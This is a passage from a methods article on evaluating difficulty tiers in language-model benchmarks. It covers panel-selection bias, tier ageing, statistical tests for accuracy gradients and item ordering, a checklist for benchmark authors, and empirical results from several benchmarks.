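Whatever the method, a panel's results can't both define the tiers and confirm them. Imagine 14 models that answer 10,000 true-or-false questions by flipping coins. The questions are all equally hard, but CMiLBench's cut-offs would still sort them into five tiers:

| | Very hard | Hard | Medium | Easy | Very easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of questions | 65 | 2,055 | 5,760 | 2,055 | 65 |
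| Panel's average accuracy | 13% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 87% |

These 14 models answer by coin flip, yet their accuracy falls smoothly from 87% in the easiest tier to 13% in the hardest. If they answered the same questions again, they would score about 50% in every tier.

Li and colleagues report that accuracy on CMiLBench falls steadily from "very easy" to "very hard", and conclude that the tiers capture the complexity of the tasks. But they measured accuracy on the same 14 models whose results set the tiers, so the average across those models had to fall. This gradient is therefore not evidence that the tiers are sound, though they may well be, since real models don't answer at random.

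They also treat low scores in the top tier as a sign of fundamental limits, noting that even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 34.5 out of 100 there. But on tasks with right and wrong answers, no item in that tier has more than two correct answers out of 14, so the panel's average can't exceed 14%. Commercial models scored 2.8 times as high as open ones on "very hard" items but only 1.2 times as high on "easy" ones. This is to be expected, because in the Rasch model the same difference in ability produces a larger ratio of scores on harder items. A model of ability 1 is 1.1 times as likely as a model of ability 0 to solve an item of difficulty −2, and 2.3 times as likely to solve one of difficulty 2.

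To test the tiers, researchers need results that played no part in setting them, ideally from models outside the panel.

### Selection by failure

*CARTE* is a set of 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the regions of France. Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran 32 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on it. They labelled a question easy if at least 80% of the models solved it, medium if 40–80% did and hard if fewer than 40% did.

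Fewer than 10% of the models solved 190 of the questions, which made those questions suspect. Random guessing among the four real options (the fifth is "I don't know") would be right 25% of the time, so something was drawing the models to wrong answers. Human reviewers researched the 190 questions and rejected 41 (22%), mostly because sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. In an earlier review of 1,092 ordinary questions, people had judged only 7% incorrect. A tier made of questions that models fail therefore collects faulty questions as well as hard ones. The 149 questions that the reviewers did not reject stayed in the hard tier, along with 788 that had no second review.

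The recheck shows that those 149 questions have answers. It doesn't show that they are hard for models in general, and the models outside the panel did far better on the hard tier:

| Accuracy without worked examples | In the panel? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luciole-23B | Yes | 99.4% | 87.7% | 37.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Yes | 98.3% | 79.7% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | No | 99.5% | 92.2% | 68.5% |
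| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 99.3% | 96.6% | 88.8% |

No panel model exceeded 41% on the hard tier, even with worked examples in the prompt. An earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have helped Gemini 3.8 Flash, but GLM-5.3 comes from another developer and still scored 68.5%. The order of the tiers held for both of these outside models, which is better evidence for the tier labels than the panel's results. The drop across tiers was 62 percentage points for the panel model Luciole-23B but 10 for Gemini. Because the outside models are also much stronger, it is unclear from these figures how much of the difference comes from selection.

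The selection effect is clearer in a weak panel model. CroissantLLM Chat answers about a fifth of the questions correctly, roughly what random guessing among the five options would give. In the run that set the tiers, it scored 25.4% on easy questions, 20.7% on medium and 17.2% on hard. With one worked example in the prompt, it scored 19.4%, 21.1% and 20.7%, so the gradient disappeared. CroissantLLM was only one of 32 models, so its answers can't have moved many questions between tiers. The gradient more likely came from biases it shared with other panel models in that run, such as a tendency to pick certain answer positions, which Almeida Carneiro and colleagues found in several models.

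*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests grammar and translation in 30 languages. For the grammar task, the researchers asked linguists to write sentences that would trick language models into misjudging whether the grammar was correct. A sentence qualified only if it tricked at least two of five panel models. The linguists were paid only for qualifying sentences. Because this gave them an incentive to submit dubious ones, two colleagues checked each sentence, and about 17% failed. The researchers then kept the 100 hardest sentences in each language, half of them with grammatical errors.

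Scores run from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (perfect), with 0 no better than chance. The best models reached 0.36. Three panel members, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1, scored −0.31, −0.24 and −0.19. They did worse than chance because the sentences were chosen for fooling models like them, and a model mostly repeats its mistakes when randomness is turned off. A fourth member, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.23, so a strong model can be on the panel and still beat chance.

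To measure the bias, Burkert and colleagues rescored every model on sentences that had qualified without input from a given developer's panel model. Relative to the rest, Meta's models gained 0.11 and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each, while Google's and OpenAI's hardly changed. The bias also affected models that weren't on the panel. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 scored lower because a related model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had helped to select the sentences. A model's score is therefore a biased measure of a benchmark's difficulty if a closely related model was on the panel.

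### Small and related panels

Related models on the same panel cause a similar problem, because they tend to fail the same items. Five of CMiLBench's 14 models are Qwen models. If all five lack some piece of knowledge, an item that depends on it can get at most nine right answers, so it can never be "very easy", even if every other model solves it. The mix of model sizes on the panel also matters. In the RankLLM study, 58% of the questions had no failures on a panel of only large models, while over 30% had no successes on each of the panels of only small or only medium-sized models. On the mixed panel, such questions made up less than 3%.

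Researchers often check a panel by dropping some of its members. When Basit and colleagues left out any one of their 12 models, the new miss counts correlated at 0.934 or higher with the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed a random half of their 30 models, the rank correlation with the full panel's difficulty scores was 0.94. These checks show that no single model determines the result, but they are easier to pass than they look, because the reduced panel's results are all part of the full panel's and the remaining models may share the same weaknesses. Comparing two panels with no model families in common would be a stricter test.

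Repeated runs of the same model give a better estimate of how often that model solves an item, but they add no information about other models. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in estimated item difficulty shrank with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Even that assumes the models are independent. Many of the 6,544 entries in the public MMLU results they analysed are variants of a few base models, and models derived from Mistral shared a recognisable response pattern.

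Their own proposal is to get more information from each model. On a multiple-choice question, many models assign a probability to each option. If one model gives the right option 40% and another gives it 95%, both may choose it, and an ordinary response matrix would then record a 1 for each. Fractional-response IRT enters 0.40 and 0.95 instead and fits the same curve as before. It can also combine results from models that have probabilities with results from models that have only right and wrong answers.

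In the simulations, when a panel had 100 models with only right and wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 without them. Adding a few models with only right and wrong answers to a panel that had probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the method gives these noisier results the same weight as the probabilities.

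The simulations assume that a model's average probability on the right option equals its accuracy, but this doesn't hold in practice. A model that always gives the right option a 60% probability will always choose it, so its accuracy is 100% but its average probability is 60%. For the 22 models with both kinds of MMLU data, the right-or-wrong answers tended to produce higher ability estimates than the probabilities. Some companies also don't release probabilities, and there is no simple probability to use for models that reason at length before answering. The method is therefore most useful for a panel of open models that answer directly and are all tested in the same way.

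### How tiers age

Tiers built from even a large and varied panel of models reflect difficulty only for the models of that time. As models improve, more items become easy for all of them, and the tiers no longer separate levels of difficulty. In *CyberCertBench*, for example, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) divided several sets of computer security questions into equal thirds by the average accuracy of the models they tested. On two older sets, MMLU Computer Security and CyberMetric80, accuracy was close to 100% in both the easy and medium thirds, even for smaller models. Dividing a set into thirds always produces a "hard" tier, even if the set contains few hard questions.

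Keppler and colleagues also had GPT-5 describe what distinguished the three tiers and then use the descriptions to sort questions it had not seen. GPT-5 scored 48% on a newer set about an industrial security standard and 24% on CyberMetric80, compared with 33% for random sorting. The samples were tiny, since a fifth of CyberMetric80 is only 16 questions, but the results fit the view that CyberMetric80's tiers no longer reflect any real difference.

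One remedy is to remove the easy questions. The researchers made a harder version of their certification questions by dropping every question that at least two of three small models solved, which left 220 of 437. Ministral 3B, one of the three, fell from 62% to 18%. Much of that fall was inevitable, because at most one of the three models had solved each remaining question, which capped their average at 33%. Qwen2.5 7B, which was not used in the filtering, fell by 25 points, and the strongest models fell only a little. The new version is therefore harder, though by less than Ministral's score suggests. One of its four sets has 14 questions left.

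Designers can also redraw the tiers using a newer panel of models, but then a score on the "hard" tier no longer refers to the same questions as before. An IRT scale avoids this problem if the items keep their relative difficulties for newer models, because old items keep their values and harder ones can be added to the same scale. It still can't measure the difficulty of an item that every model solves, because a lower estimate always fits the results better.

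## How can a difficulty gradient be tested?

The claim that accuracy falls as tasks get harder can mean three things. The weakest version is an average gradient, in which accuracy averaged over models falls from easier tiers to harder ones. A stronger version is that accuracy falls for each model. The strongest is a shared item order, in which items have the same order of difficulty for every model.

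| Claim | Tests that suit it |
|---|---|
| Average gradient | Size of each step between neighbouring tiers, rank correlation or trend test, on results pooled over models |
| Gradient in each model | The same tests on each model separately, or a regression with separate tier effects for each model |
| Shared item order | Guttman errors, Mokken coefficients, correlations of item difficulty between groups of models |

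Average accuracy can fall as difficulty rises even when some models do better on harder tiers. If two models' accuracy falls from 90% in an easy tier to 50% in a hard one while a third's rises from 50% to 60%, the average still falls from 77% to 53%. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports an average across models that falls over four tiers, from "easy" to "impossible". *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked models individually on questions about Indian financial regulation and found that accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard for only 3 of 12.

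Even if accuracy falls for every model, the models may disagree about the items:

| Chance of a right answer | Easy item 1 | Easy item 2 | Hard item 1 | Hard item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 20% | 60% |

Both models average 70% on the easy items and 40% on the hard ones. But model A scores lower on easy item 2 than on hard item 1, while model B scores much higher on easy item 2 than on hard item 1.

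Koopman and Braeken (2024), in *Investigating the Ordering Structure of Clustered Items Using Nonparametric Item Response Theory*, draw similar distinctions for educational tests whose items come in ordered groups. They also separate the order of items in different groups from the order of items within a group. Only the order between tiers matters for a graded benchmark, because its labels don't specify which of two "hard" items is harder.

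The evidence needed depends on how the tiers will be used. An average gradient is enough to show that the labels carry some information about difficulty for models. Users need a gradient in a particular model's results to predict from the labels where that model will struggle. A shared item order matters when users want to skip the easy tiers for a strong model, because skipping them assumes that the model would have solved those items.

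### Preparing the test

Authors should set the tiers before they see the results that will test them. If they move items between tiers until accuracy falls smoothly, that pattern is no longer evidence for the labels. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* kept its labels after nine of the 12 models broke the expected order, and reported the failure as a weakness of the labels. Authors who change their tiers after seeing the results need new items or new models to test them on.

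Researchers should also decide in advance how to handle faulty items, since a wrong answer key can make an easy item look hard. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, find such items by measuring how closely success on each item tracks success on the others. On three AI benchmarks, their method ranked a faulty item as more suspicious than a sound one 86–91% of the time. The method can't distinguish a wrong answer key from an item that needs an unusual skill, so people should check the flagged items and remove only those with real faults. Removing every flagged item would make a shared item order look better supported than it is.

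The next step is to choose the models. Tiers built from a panel's results need testing on models from outside the panel, preferably from other model families. Authors without enough outside models can build the tiers from 80% of their models, measure the gradient on the other 20%, and repeat with different splits. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used an 80/20 split of models to check whether a reduced set of items ranked unseen models in the same order as the full benchmark did. A split for testing tiers should keep each model family on one side. Tiers based on structure or human results don't depend on a panel, so they can be tested on any model, unless the designers tuned them to one model, as NOLLI's designers did with Gemini 3 Flash.

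Each model should attempt each item several times. A single run gives only a 1 or a 0, which can't distinguish an item that a model solves 90% of the time from one it solves 40% of the time. Repeated runs are most useful for ordering individual items by difficulty, and less useful for comparing whole tiers, where the number of items usually matters more than the number of runs.

On multiple-choice items, authors should correct for guessing. If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share it knows is

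(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 62.5% on four-option questions to 50%. The correction matters most when the number of options differs between tiers. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions in each tier without guessing, but the easy tier has two options per question and the hard tier has four. If it guesses on the rest, it will score about 70% on the easy tier and 55% on the hard tier, and the 15-point gradient will come entirely from guessing. The correction removes that gradient but enlarges the margin of error, by a third when there are four options. It is too simple for questions with a tempting wrong option, on which models may do worse than chance.

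Finally, the tiers should have the same mix of topics and formats. In *EuraGovExam*, Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on scanned questions from civil service exams in five regions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1% on Taiwanese questions and 31.3% on Japanese ones, so an easy tier of Taiwanese questions and a hard tier of Japanese ones would show a 65-point gradient for that model. Harder exams could explain some of this gap, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was only eight points, so much of Gemini 3 Pro's probably comes from how it handles Japanese documents. Across the 28 models, the variance in accuracy between regions was 2.5 times the variance between subjects.

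Topic can also affect accuracy more than the labelled difficulty does. On the MRI questions that Basit and colleagues tested, the intended difficulty levels hardly affected accuracy. But accuracy averaged only 67.9% on the lowest-scoring topic, early "isolated syndromes" that may develop into multiple sclerosis, which was almost ten points below the lowest average for any difficulty level.

The cleanest solution is to use the same content in every tier. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tests how often models break the formatting of Markdown documents at four levels of formatting complexity. Every level uses the same 180 programming tasks, so a difference between levels can't come from the tasks. Where researchers can't reuse content across tiers, they can calculate the gradient within each topic and format, then average the results, giving each topic the same weight in every tier.

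### Estimating each step

The most informative result is the size of each step, meaning the accuracy in one tier minus the accuracy in the next harder one. Each step needs an interval that shows how much its size might have changed with different items.

A common way to get a confidence interval for each step is the bootstrap. For tiers of 30 items, a program draws 30 items at random from each tier, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws an item, it includes that item's results from every model and every run. It then recalculates the steps, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each step. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* resampled whole items 9,999 times.

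If several items share a reading passage or a template, the program should draw the whole group, because those items tend to be easy or hard together. A similar choice arose in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), which tested whether false alarms changed over five generations of Claude models. Each generation had 24 runs with four errors to judge in each, giving 24 observations if counted by run or 96 if counted by error. The paper reports the trend test both ways instead of only the stronger result.

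The bootstrap fails when a model solves every item in a tier, because every resample also scores 100% and the interval has no width. A Wilson interval, which Lee and Kang use for their failure rates, avoids this. For 30 right answers out of 30, it runs from 89% to 100%. If a model scores about 100% in each of the three easiest tiers, its scores are not evidence for or against the labelled order of those tiers, and authors need weaker models to test it.

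### How many items a tier needs

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in one tier and 50% in the next. With *n* different items in each tier and one attempt at each, the standard error of the step is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 30 items, this is 12.8 percentage points, which is larger than the true step of 10. The harder tier will therefore score higher about 22% of the time, counting a tie as half:

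| Items per tier | Chance that the harder tier scores higher | 95% margin of error for the step | Chance that the interval shows a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22% | ±25 points | 12% |
| 50 | 16% | ±19 points | 17% |
| 100 | 8% | ±14 points | 30% |
| 200 | 2% | ±10 points | 52% |
| 400 | 0.2% | ±7 points | 82% |

The last column is the chance that the interval contains only falls in score from the easier tier to the harder one. Getting the tiers in the right order takes far fewer items than showing that the order is not due to chance. With 100 items per tier, the model will usually score lower in the harder tier, but the result will be statistically convincing less than a third of the time.

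Each additional tier makes it more likely that a model's scores will fall out of order by chance. If a model's true accuracies in three tiers are 60%, 50% and 40%, and each tier has 30 items, its scores will come out in the right order a little over half the time. Some of the nine models that broke the expected order in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* may have done so by chance, particularly as the hard tier had only 64 items.

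More runs or more models are a poor substitute for more items. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on the average item in a tier, and its chances on individual items vary around that with a standard deviation of 30 points. The variance of one answer is 0.25. Of this, 0.09 (0.3 squared) comes from which items are in the tier, and the remaining 0.16 comes from luck on each attempt. Repeated runs reduce only the second part:

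| Items | Runs per item | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.9 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 points |

No number of runs on the same 30 items would bring the standard error below 5.5 points.

Models that find the same items hard also do not provide independent confirmations of a gradient. If 20 such models, all equally strong, each answer the 30 items once, the standard error of their average is 5.7 points. Treating the 600 answers as independent would give 2.0. Similarly, if 12 models all score higher on level 5 than on level 4, a few unusually easy items in level 5 could have raised all 12 scores, so the 1 in 4,096 chance of 12 coins all landing heads does not apply. Testing more models shows whether the pattern on these items extends to other models, but only new items can show whether it extends beyond these items.

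### Tests of an overall trend

Several tests combine the tiers into one result, which makes them better at detecting a gradient than separate tests of each step.

A rank correlation is the simplest test. The analyst ranks the items by their difficulty label and by how often models solve them, then measures how closely the two orders match. A Spearman correlation of −1 means accuracy always falls as difficulty rises, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way. The test works best with continuous difficulty ratings. With only three or five tiers, many items tie on difficulty, so the correlation won't reach −1 if accuracy varies within each tier, even if the tiers are perfectly ordered.

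Even when difficulty and accuracy are strongly correlated, accuracy at some difficulty levels can depart far from the trend. On the 200 competition mathematics problems in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, the correlation between human difficulty and model accuracy was −0.49, with an interval from −0.59 to −0.36. When the researchers sorted the problems into ten bins by difficulty, accuracy without special prompting was 99% in the easiest bin and 52% in the hardest, but 98% in the second-hardest. The bins averaged 20 problems each, so the 98% could be due to chance in which problems fell into that bin.

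Trend tests use the tiers directly. The Cochran–Armitage test gives the tiers evenly spaced scores, such as −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for four tiers, and multiplies each tier's success or failure rate by its score. With *n* items in each tier, *s* for the scores, *p* for the rates and p̄ for the average rate, the test statistic is

Z = Σ(s × p) / √(p̄ × (1 − p̄) × Σs² / n)

By convention, a Z beyond 1.96 in either direction is statistically significant.

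Lee and Kang used this test to check whether formatting failures become more common as complexity rises. For Qwen3-7B, the failure rates at the four levels were 53.7%, 13.2%, 47.0% and 52.6%. The test found a significant upward trend (Z = 3.20), even though the model failed slightly less often at level 4 than at level 1. The outer levels contribute 1.5 × (52.6 − 53.7), or about −1.7, and the inner levels contribute 0.5 × (47.0 − 13.2), or about 16.9. The whole trend therefore comes from the jump between levels 2 and 3. The failure rate fell by about 40 points between levels 1 and 2, but a test for a straight-line trend does not assess that drop separately. Pooling all nine models gave a Z of 6.17, although the trend was significant in only five of them.

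The Jonckheere–Terpstra test doesn't assume that the tiers are evenly spaced. It compares every pair of items from different tiers and counts how often models do better on the item with the easier label. If the labels were unrelated to model performance, this would happen in about half of the pairs. Like the Cochran–Armitage test, it can give a significant result even when models do better on one tier than on the next easier one.

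Logistic regression can handle tiers, models and items together. A suitable version is

log-odds of a right answer = model's ability − tier's difficulty − item's deviation from its tier

This is the Rasch model with each item's difficulty split into a tier average and a deviation. Leaving out the deviations would treat different models' answers to the same item as independent and make the margins of error too small. The analyst has to treat the deviations as random draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. If each item had a separate, unrestricted difficulty instead, the tier averages could not be estimated, because each item belongs to only one tier.

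The analyst tests for a gradient in each model by giving it its own set of tier effects. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* used a simpler regression with one slope for difficulty and random effects for items. This regression assumes that the log-odds fall in a straight line, so it can estimate how steep the gradient is but can't detect a tier that is out of order.

Isotonic regression fits the scores as closely as possible with a sequence that never rises as the tiers get harder, but need not fall in a straight line. It compares neighbouring tiers, and wherever the harder one has the higher score, it replaces both scores with their average. Suppose four equally large tiers have accuracies of 80%, 60%, 66% and 40%. The second and third are out of order, so the fitted sequence is 80%, 63%, 63% and 40%. If the new average were higher than the score in the tier before it, the method would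 average in that tier too, and continue until no tier scored higher than an easier one.

The fit measures how serious the violations are. In this example, the fitted sequence accounts for 98% of the variance between the four tier scores, so the six-point rise is a small exception to a steep fall. But isotonic regression finds the best falling sequence even in scores that vary only by chance, so a good fit doesn't prove there is a gradient. The analyst can test whether a violation is more than noise by simulating many sets of answers from the fitted sequence and counting how often a violation at least as large appears.

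*Incoherent Values?* (2026) shows why it helps to report more than one of these measures. It tests whether models' preferences rise across seven ordered tiers, using a strict check of every step, isotonic regression and the Jonckheere–Terpstra test. One small dip can make a sequence fail the strict check, and the other two measures help to distinguish such a sequence from one with no consistent order.

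### Testing every step

A claim that accuracy falls at every step needs a test of every step. Finding no significant rises isn't enough, because with 30 items per tier, even a real rise of ten points would usually go undetected. Zhao and Kaplan (2025), in *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity*, recommend also testing the opposite hypothesis, that accuracy stays level or rises at a given step, and counting the step as a fall only if the data reject it.

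Testing several steps raises the chance of getting at least one false result by luck. Zhao and Kaplan's procedure limits the chance of even one false rejection, usually to 5%. It takes account of how the estimates are related, since neighbouring steps share a tier. Holm's correction is simpler but often a little stricter than necessary. Suppose the four steps between five tiers have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.03 and 0.20. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.001 and 0.004 pass, but 0.03 fails because it is above 0.025, so the analyst can claim a fall at two of the four steps.

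Zhao and Kaplan present such results as two sets. For tiers, the inner set contains the steps where the data establish a fall, and the outer set contains all the steps where the data don't rule one out. In the example, the inner set has two steps and the outer set has all four, provided that none shows a significant rise.

It is harder to establish that scores fall at all four steps. Each step has to pass its own test at the 5% level, but the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim fails if any one of them does. If the true drop at every step is ten points and each tier has 400 items, all four tests will pass only about 60% of the time. Most benchmarks are too small to support a claim this strong about a single model, and authors can reasonably make a weaker one. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, for example, reports a strong correlation between two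 of its measures but does not call the relationship strictly monotonic, because one pair of models was out of order.

### Testing the order of items

Koopman and Braeken check for a shared order by first comparing groups of items, which correspond to tiers. For each pair of groups, they sort the test-takers by their total score on all the other groups, because luck on the compared items would otherwise affect both the sorting and the result. They then check whether the supposedly easier group has the higher average among both low and high scorers. If the groups keep their order, Koopman and Braeken then repeat the check for individual items from different groups.

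Koopman and Braeken tried this on a Norwegian grammar test that 210 children had taken, with 80 items in 20 groups of four. The groups were meant to get steadily harder, but the 15th was harder than the four after it. Once they had moved it to 19th place, no pair of groups was significantly out of order. Many individual items still were, in about 2% of the pairs of items from different groups. The test therefore has an order of groups that seems to hold for all the children, but not an order of items. The evidence for the corrected order is weaker than it looks, because they used the same children's answers to choose the order and to check it.

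The method needs many test-takers. Koopman and Braeken had 210 children, nearly always enough to form only two groups by score, so they call their sample smaller than desirable. Results from 20 models could reveal large violations of item order but could not rule out moderate ones.

Another approach is to count Guttman errors. For a pair of items, a Guttman error is a test-taker who solves the harder item and fails the easier one. The coefficient of reproducibility counts departures from a Guttman pattern without asking how many would occur by chance. The Mokken coefficient, H, makes that comparison. *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* gives it as

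H = 1 − observed errors / expected errors

where the expected errors are those that would occur if success on one item had nothing to do with success on the other. Suppose that, out of 20 models, 14 solve the easier item and 8 solve the harder one. The expected number of errors is 20 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4. If one model makes the error, H is 0.58, and if two do, it is 0.17. A single model can therefore change the result for one pair completely. For a whole benchmark, the analyst adds up the observed and expected errors over all pairs before dividing, which gives a more stable figure.

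By convention, an H below 0.3 is too low for a usable scale, 0.3 to 0.4 is weak, 0.4 to 0.5 is medium and anything higher is strong. But *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* explains that H mainly measures how well the items put the test-takers in order. H also tends to be higher when the models differ widely in ability, so a panel that ranges from very small models to the best available can have a high H even if some items change places in the difficulty order.

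To measure how consistently models order the items, researchers swap the rows and columns of the response matrix and calculate the same coefficient, now called H^T. An item counts as an error, or reversal, when a weaker model solves it and a stronger one fails it. If one model solves 70 of 100 items and another solves 50, the expected number of reversals is 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 15. If there are only 6, H^T for that pair of models is 0.60. Koopman and Braeken warn that H^T can be well above zero even when items change order between weak and strong test-takers. They use it to measure the strength of an order only after the direct check has found no violations.

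They also add a version of H^T that measures how much of the order lies between groups of items. It counts cases where the stronger test-taker fails one item in a group and the weaker one solves a different item in the same group. If this version is nearly as high as H^T, the groups account for almost all of the order. In the grammar test, H^T was 0.69 and the group version was 95% as high. For a graded benchmark, a similar result would mean that the tier labels capture most of the order of difficulty.

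Counting errors for each test-taker can also be useful. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, a study of a reasoning test, removed the 14 people with more than 15 Guttman errors each, about 1% of the sample, because their answers looked suspicious. A model with an unusually high count may have memorised some hard items, or the scoring program may have misread its answers. But the model may also have different strengths from the others, which is what a test of shared item order is meant to detect. Authors should therefore remove a model only if they find a specific fault.

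The last method is to estimate each item's difficulty separately in two groups of models and correlate the results. Cong and colleagues did this with random halves of their 17 models and found a correlation of about 0.79 on both datasets. Comparing random halves measures the noise in the estimates, but it can't reveal differences between kinds of model, because each half contains a mixture. Finding those differences requires dividing the models by family or strength.

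The correlation between random halves then serves as the baseline for comparing weak and strong models. Suppose random halves correlate at 0.79, while weak and strong models, in groups of the same size, correlate at 0.50. Noise alone would not explain the lower figure, so different items are probably hard for the two groups. If weak and strong models also correlated at 0.79, there would be no sign that the order of difficulty differs between them. The comparison should leave out items that nearly all the strong models solve or nearly all the weak ones fail, because their difficulty can't be reliably ranked within that group.

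With more than two groups, Kendall's W summarises the agreement between their difficulty orders in a single number, from 0 for none to 1 for identical orders. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used it to compare the difficulty order of the same items in different languages. To find the items responsible for any disagreement, the study took the quarter of items whose rank varied least between languages as anchors, used them to put each language's difficulty estimates on the English scale, and then looked for items whose difficulty still differed. The same method could compare model families.

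The choice of method can affect the conclusion. *Zipbench* (2026) ran 20 models repeatedly on each of four benchmarks and found that a single order of items fitted all of them reasonably well. Each model had a high success rate up to some point in the order and a low one after it. *JE-IRT* (2025) argues that no such order exists, partly because weaker models often solve items that stronger ones fail. This alone is weak evidence, since the Rasch model also predicts many such reversals by chance. Its better evidence is that many items had a discrimination of zero or less, which means that stronger models were no more likely to solve them. *Zipbench*'s result doesn't rule this out, because whole models can have broadly similar curves even when individual items are out of place.

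### A checklist for benchmark authors

- State whether the claim is about the average over models, each model or the order of items.
- Publish the tier boundaries, the rules for removing items and the main test before collecting the results.
- Name every model that helped to write, select or grade the items, and test the tiers on models from other families.
- Report the number of items in each tier, along with their topics, formats and number of answer options.
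- Run each item several times and correct multiple-choice scores for guessing, but spend spare budget on more items first.
- Give the size of every step for every model, including steps that go the wrong way, with intervals that resample whole items.
- Add a trend test if it helps, but don't present it as proof that accuracy falls at every step.
- For a claim about item order, report how many models took part and how many pairs of items were out of order, as well as any coefficient.
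- Release each model's answer to each item. Lee and Kang could not run a later experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 because it was no longer available, but its earlier answers are still in their public dataset.

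## Does accuracy fall with difficulty in practice?

Models usually do worse on harder tasks, but there are enough exceptions that benchmark authors can't assume this pattern will hold. The decline is clearest in contests and chess puzzles, where difficulty ratings come from many people's attempts. It is less reliable where the labels come from a count, such as the number of reasoning steps, or from a few people's judgment.

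### Contests and chess puzzles

*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* tested five open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemma 4, on 200 items from each of three parts of Easy2Hard-Bench. Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose on all three:

| | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Accuracy in easiest of ten bins | Accuracy in hardest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess chess puzzles | −0.66 | −0.73 to −0.57 | 67.3% | 6.2% |
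| Codeforces programming | −0.53 | −0.64 to −0.41 | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| AMC mathematics | −0.49 | −0.59 to −0.36 | 99.0% | 52.0% |

The correlations use accuracy averaged over the five models and five ways of running them. The last two columns use only the simplest way, a single answer with no special prompt.

All three intervals are well below zero, so chance in the choice of items is unlikely to explain the gradient. But ratings predict accuracy much less well for a single item than for a whole bin. Squaring the correlations suggests that human difficulty accounts for about 44% of the variation in item ranks in chess, 28% in programming and 24% in mathematics. The mathematics figure is probably low because of a ceiling effect, since the models solved 89% of the problems. Accuracy also didn't fall at every step across the ten bins, and was 98% in the second-hardest mathematics bin.

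Individual models can differ greatly from these average gradients. GLM 4.7 Flash solved only 5% of the chess puzzles, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. Some failures had little to do with chess skill. Gemma 4 used up its allowance of 120,000 tokens (word fragments) without giving an answer on 49 of the 200 puzzles, and each counted as wrong. If these were mostly hard puzzles, the limit made the gradient steeper.

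The researchers also had models revise their answers, choose among three attempts, or debate a second copy of themselves. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but the gains were not detectably larger on hard items than on easy ones.

### Questions that become more specialised

*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) tested factual knowledge with chains of follow-up questions. A program asks a model about a subject, picks concepts from its correct answers, and asks more specialised questions about them. The questions progress through three main tiers: common knowledge (from Wikipedia summaries), textbook knowledge (from detailed Wikipedia sections) and professional knowledge (from sources such as clinical guidelines).

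Five commercial models took the test in medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing, for a total of 20 runs. Accuracy was 92–100% on common questions, 52–84% on textbook questions and 17–77% on professional ones. Each model's average accuracy across subjects fell from each tier to the next. The same was true of 18 of the 19 individual runs with a score in every tier. In the other run, accuracy rose from 76% on textbook questions to 77% on professional ones.

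The test is designed to stop some runs before the professional tier. Each tier has three depths of 30 questions each. After each depth, the program multiplies all the accuracies so far and stops the run if the product is below 20%. A model that scores 97% at each common depth therefore needs just over 60% at each textbook depth to reach the professional tier. Model E (Sheppert doesn't name the models) scored 52% on textbook questions in constitutional law and never reached the professional tier.

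This selection should make the gradient look smaller, because the stronger runs continue, and they continue on topics where the model has already answered correctly. Two other features could make it look larger. First, a run ends just after a poor result, and that result counts towards its last tier. Four runs ended at the first professional depth, so their professional scores, between 17% and 47%, are based only on the results that stopped them. Second, the program marks a question as failed when it can't find a verifiable fact to ask about, and this happens more often at specialist levels. If those questions count as wrong answers, part of the decline comes from the program's failure to find facts.

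Neither problem should matter much for the first step, where average accuracy fell from about 98% to 71%. The size of the second step, from 71% to about 44%, is less certain. Model E's results also need caution because they include a professional score in medicine, even though that run supposedly ended at the last textbook depth.

### Errors on easy tasks

Accuracy can fall steeply with difficulty and still be poor on easy tasks. The classic study of this is by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text, and others had further training to follow instructions. There were five kinds of task:

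| Task | What the model has to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
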